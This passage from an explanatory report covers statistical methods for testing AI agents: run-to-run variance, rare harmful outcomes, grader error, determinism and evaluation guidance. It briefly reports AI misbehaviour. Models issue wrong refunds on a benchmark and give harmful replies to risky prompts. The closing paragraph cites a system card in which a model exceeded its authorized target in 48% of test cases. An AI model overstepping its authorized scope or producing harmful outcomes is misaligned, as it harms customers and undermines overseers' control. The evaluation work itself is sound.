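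Chen recommends that anyone who removes a component also report how much the unchanged pipeline's results vary between runs, and check whether the component can affect the measured result. Chen adds that the paper's confidence intervals, which come from resampling patients, leave out the variation between runs. This caveat is too pessimistic if each patient's result varies independently, because every difference between two runs already includes the random variation in both. The intervals would then miss only disturbances that affect many patients in the same run, such as a server change. Alternating runs of the two versions over the same period also reduces that risk.

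### Counting harmful outcomes separately

A success rate counts both a wrong refund and an unhelpful answer as failures, but their consequences are very different. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model tested on a customer-service benchmark. The researchers found this by checking full transcripts, and the final scores alone would not have revealed it.

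Harmful outcomes also need a separate count because a low rate matters more as the number of conversations grows. If a harmful outcome has probability $p$ in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the probability of at least one harmful outcome is about 10% in 100 conversations, 63% in 1,000 and over 99.9% in 10,000. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful outcome. But if the harm comes from a label that occurs in 1% of runs and leads to harm in 10% of those, 29 runs with the label set by hand have a 95% chance of revealing it.

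Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied this kind of calculation to repeated safety tests. Four models, all small or dated by late 2026, received 90 risky prompts from a safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt three times in a conventional test and 100 times in a deeper one, both at temperature zero. A model then labeled the replies. For two of the models, the failure rates in the deeper test depended heavily on the definition of failure:

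| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful reply, or no refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful reply, no refusal, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate is 2.5, 4 or 11 times as high as GPT-OSS's, depending on how failure is defined. A single rate would hide that many of GPT-OSS's failures were merely incoherent.

For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record in the deeper test. The count of perfect records depends on the number of replies, as does Larsen's count of requests with mixed labels, though Broadwater takes the drop as evidence that conventional tests hide failures. Even three replies per prompt can give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Collecting 100 replies is useful for identifying the prompts that fail occasionally.

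Grader errors are a particular problem at such low rates. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, those errors could account for most of a recorded harm rate of 1.3%. A person should read every reply the grader flags as harmful, plus a sample of the rest.

### Why independence may fail

Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by 100,000 to estimate the number of incidents in that many queries, which gives 5,361 harmful replies for Gemma. This estimate assumes that every query is like the risky ones in the test. If only one in a thousand real queries were like these, the same rate would give about five harmful replies per 100,000 queries.

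Whether conversations fail independently affects the chance of having at least one incident, but not the expected number. Suppose the provider handles 1,000 conversations a day. On one day in a hundred, a faulty update makes 10% of them harmful, and on all other days none are. The average rate is 0.1%, or one incident a day. If conversations failed independently at that rate, 63% of days would have at least one incident. Here only 1% of days do, but each of those days has about a hundred. An engineer who tested only on a day without the faulty update would find no incidents.

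Repeated attempts at the same request can be treated as independent only if every request has the same failure rate. If each risky prompt had a 5.4% chance of producing a harmful reply, a user who tried one prompt twenty times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one. That chance would be only 5.4% if 5.4% of the prompts always failed and the rest never did.

The same grouping affects the margin of error. Treating Gemma's 9,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points for its rate of harmful replies. If each prompt always got the same kind of reply, there would effectively be only 90 observations, and the standard error would be ten times as large. Repeated replies are often alike at temperature zero, so the larger value is probably closer to the truth. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated replies would make the uncertainty estimates too small.

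### The dispute over determinism

Engineers want to reproduce the harmful outcomes they find, and many would like every run to be exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab, whose software keeps the order of addition constant, treats variation between identical requests as a bug. With exact replay, an engineer can change one node, rerun a failed conversation and know that any difference came from the change.

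A weaker form of replay is already practical with hosted models. *EDGE* (Kulathumani, Nagar and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework from the software company Salesforce, sends an agent the same customer messages several times and measures how often it takes the same path through its nodes. The paper suggests doing this with real conversations after deployment. The method works less well when the agent's replies vary, because a stored answer such as "Red" makes no sense if the agent didn't ask about the router's lights this time.

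Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making exact repeatability the default goal because it reduces a model's distribution of replies to one standard answer per prompt. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, a test that always takes the most likely reply may show a refusal on every run. They also warn that an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system can defeat it with that prompt every time.

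They propose two other goals. *Distributional reproducibility* means that outcomes keep the same frequencies across seeds, hardware and server load, even though single runs differ. *Semantic stability* means that the reply keeps the same meaning and still complies with safety rules when the wording changes. Checking the first goal requires a statistical test. If "complaint" occurred in 60 of 100 runs last month and 48 of 100 this month, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time even if the distribution had not changed, so the engineer has no strong evidence of a change.

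The objection to testing only the most likely reply is sound when the deployed system uses random sampling, because the test then covers a different system from the one customers use. But a test at temperature zero can overstate the risk as well as understate it. In Broadwater's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate, including gibberish, was about 8% at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. If the deployed system is deterministic, repeating a message gives the same result, so the engineer has to vary the customer's wording instead.

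Much of the dispute arises because "deterministic" can mean either always choosing the most likely token or making the computation repeatable. Joshi and colleagues separate the two, and they accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. An engineer who controls the server can use deterministic inference with a thousand different seeds to produce the full range of outcomes, and can replay any run from its recorded seed. The remaining disagreement is about whether repeatability is worth the slower inference.

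An audit of a past conversation may not need deterministic inference, because a complete log contains each node's input and output, which is enough to establish what the system did. An auditor needs exact replay to find out what would have happened in that one run with a different prompt or label. For most decisions about a system, the change in the distribution of outcomes over many runs is more useful.

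### Official guidance and system cards

In November 2024, before the official guidance appeared, Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators report a standard error with every score, treat related questions as a group, compare models question by question, and sample several answers per question. He advised against lowering the temperature just to make the scores less noisy.

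NIST opened a draft guide to benchmark tests, AI 800-2, for public comment from January to March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says they cover both language models and agent systems. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They want a basic requirement that evaluators repeat runs and report each task's variance. Their study of 14 models used five runs per task, which can reveal inconsistency across a suite but is too few to find rare outcomes in a single case.

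NIST's later publication, AI 800-3, does separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one of its examples, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. NIST explains that the models' results on individual questions were more consistent for the tables than for the arguments, which the averages didn't show.

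In the guide mentioned earlier, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per question, with the number depending on the evaluator's budget, and notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero. It also asks evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, although the network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them. The UK AI Security Institute, a member of the network, announced the guide in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

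The number of repetitions needed depends on the purpose. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) found that using two runs instead of one removed about 83% of the errors in the order of a model ranking, and recommends at least two whenever models sample their replies. But two runs give little information about a single case, because they will agree half the time even if its success rate is exactly 50%.

AI companies' reports use repeated runs, but often publish only an average. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are generally averages over five trials, while the scores for competing models come from their developers' reports. An average of five trials is more precise than a single score, but it doesn't show how many tasks had different results between trials. Scores from different companies may also reflect different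 settings.

This problem is more acute for safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. How much a 0% result shows depends on the number of runs, since zero in 20 is compatible with a much higher true rate than zero in 1,000. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.
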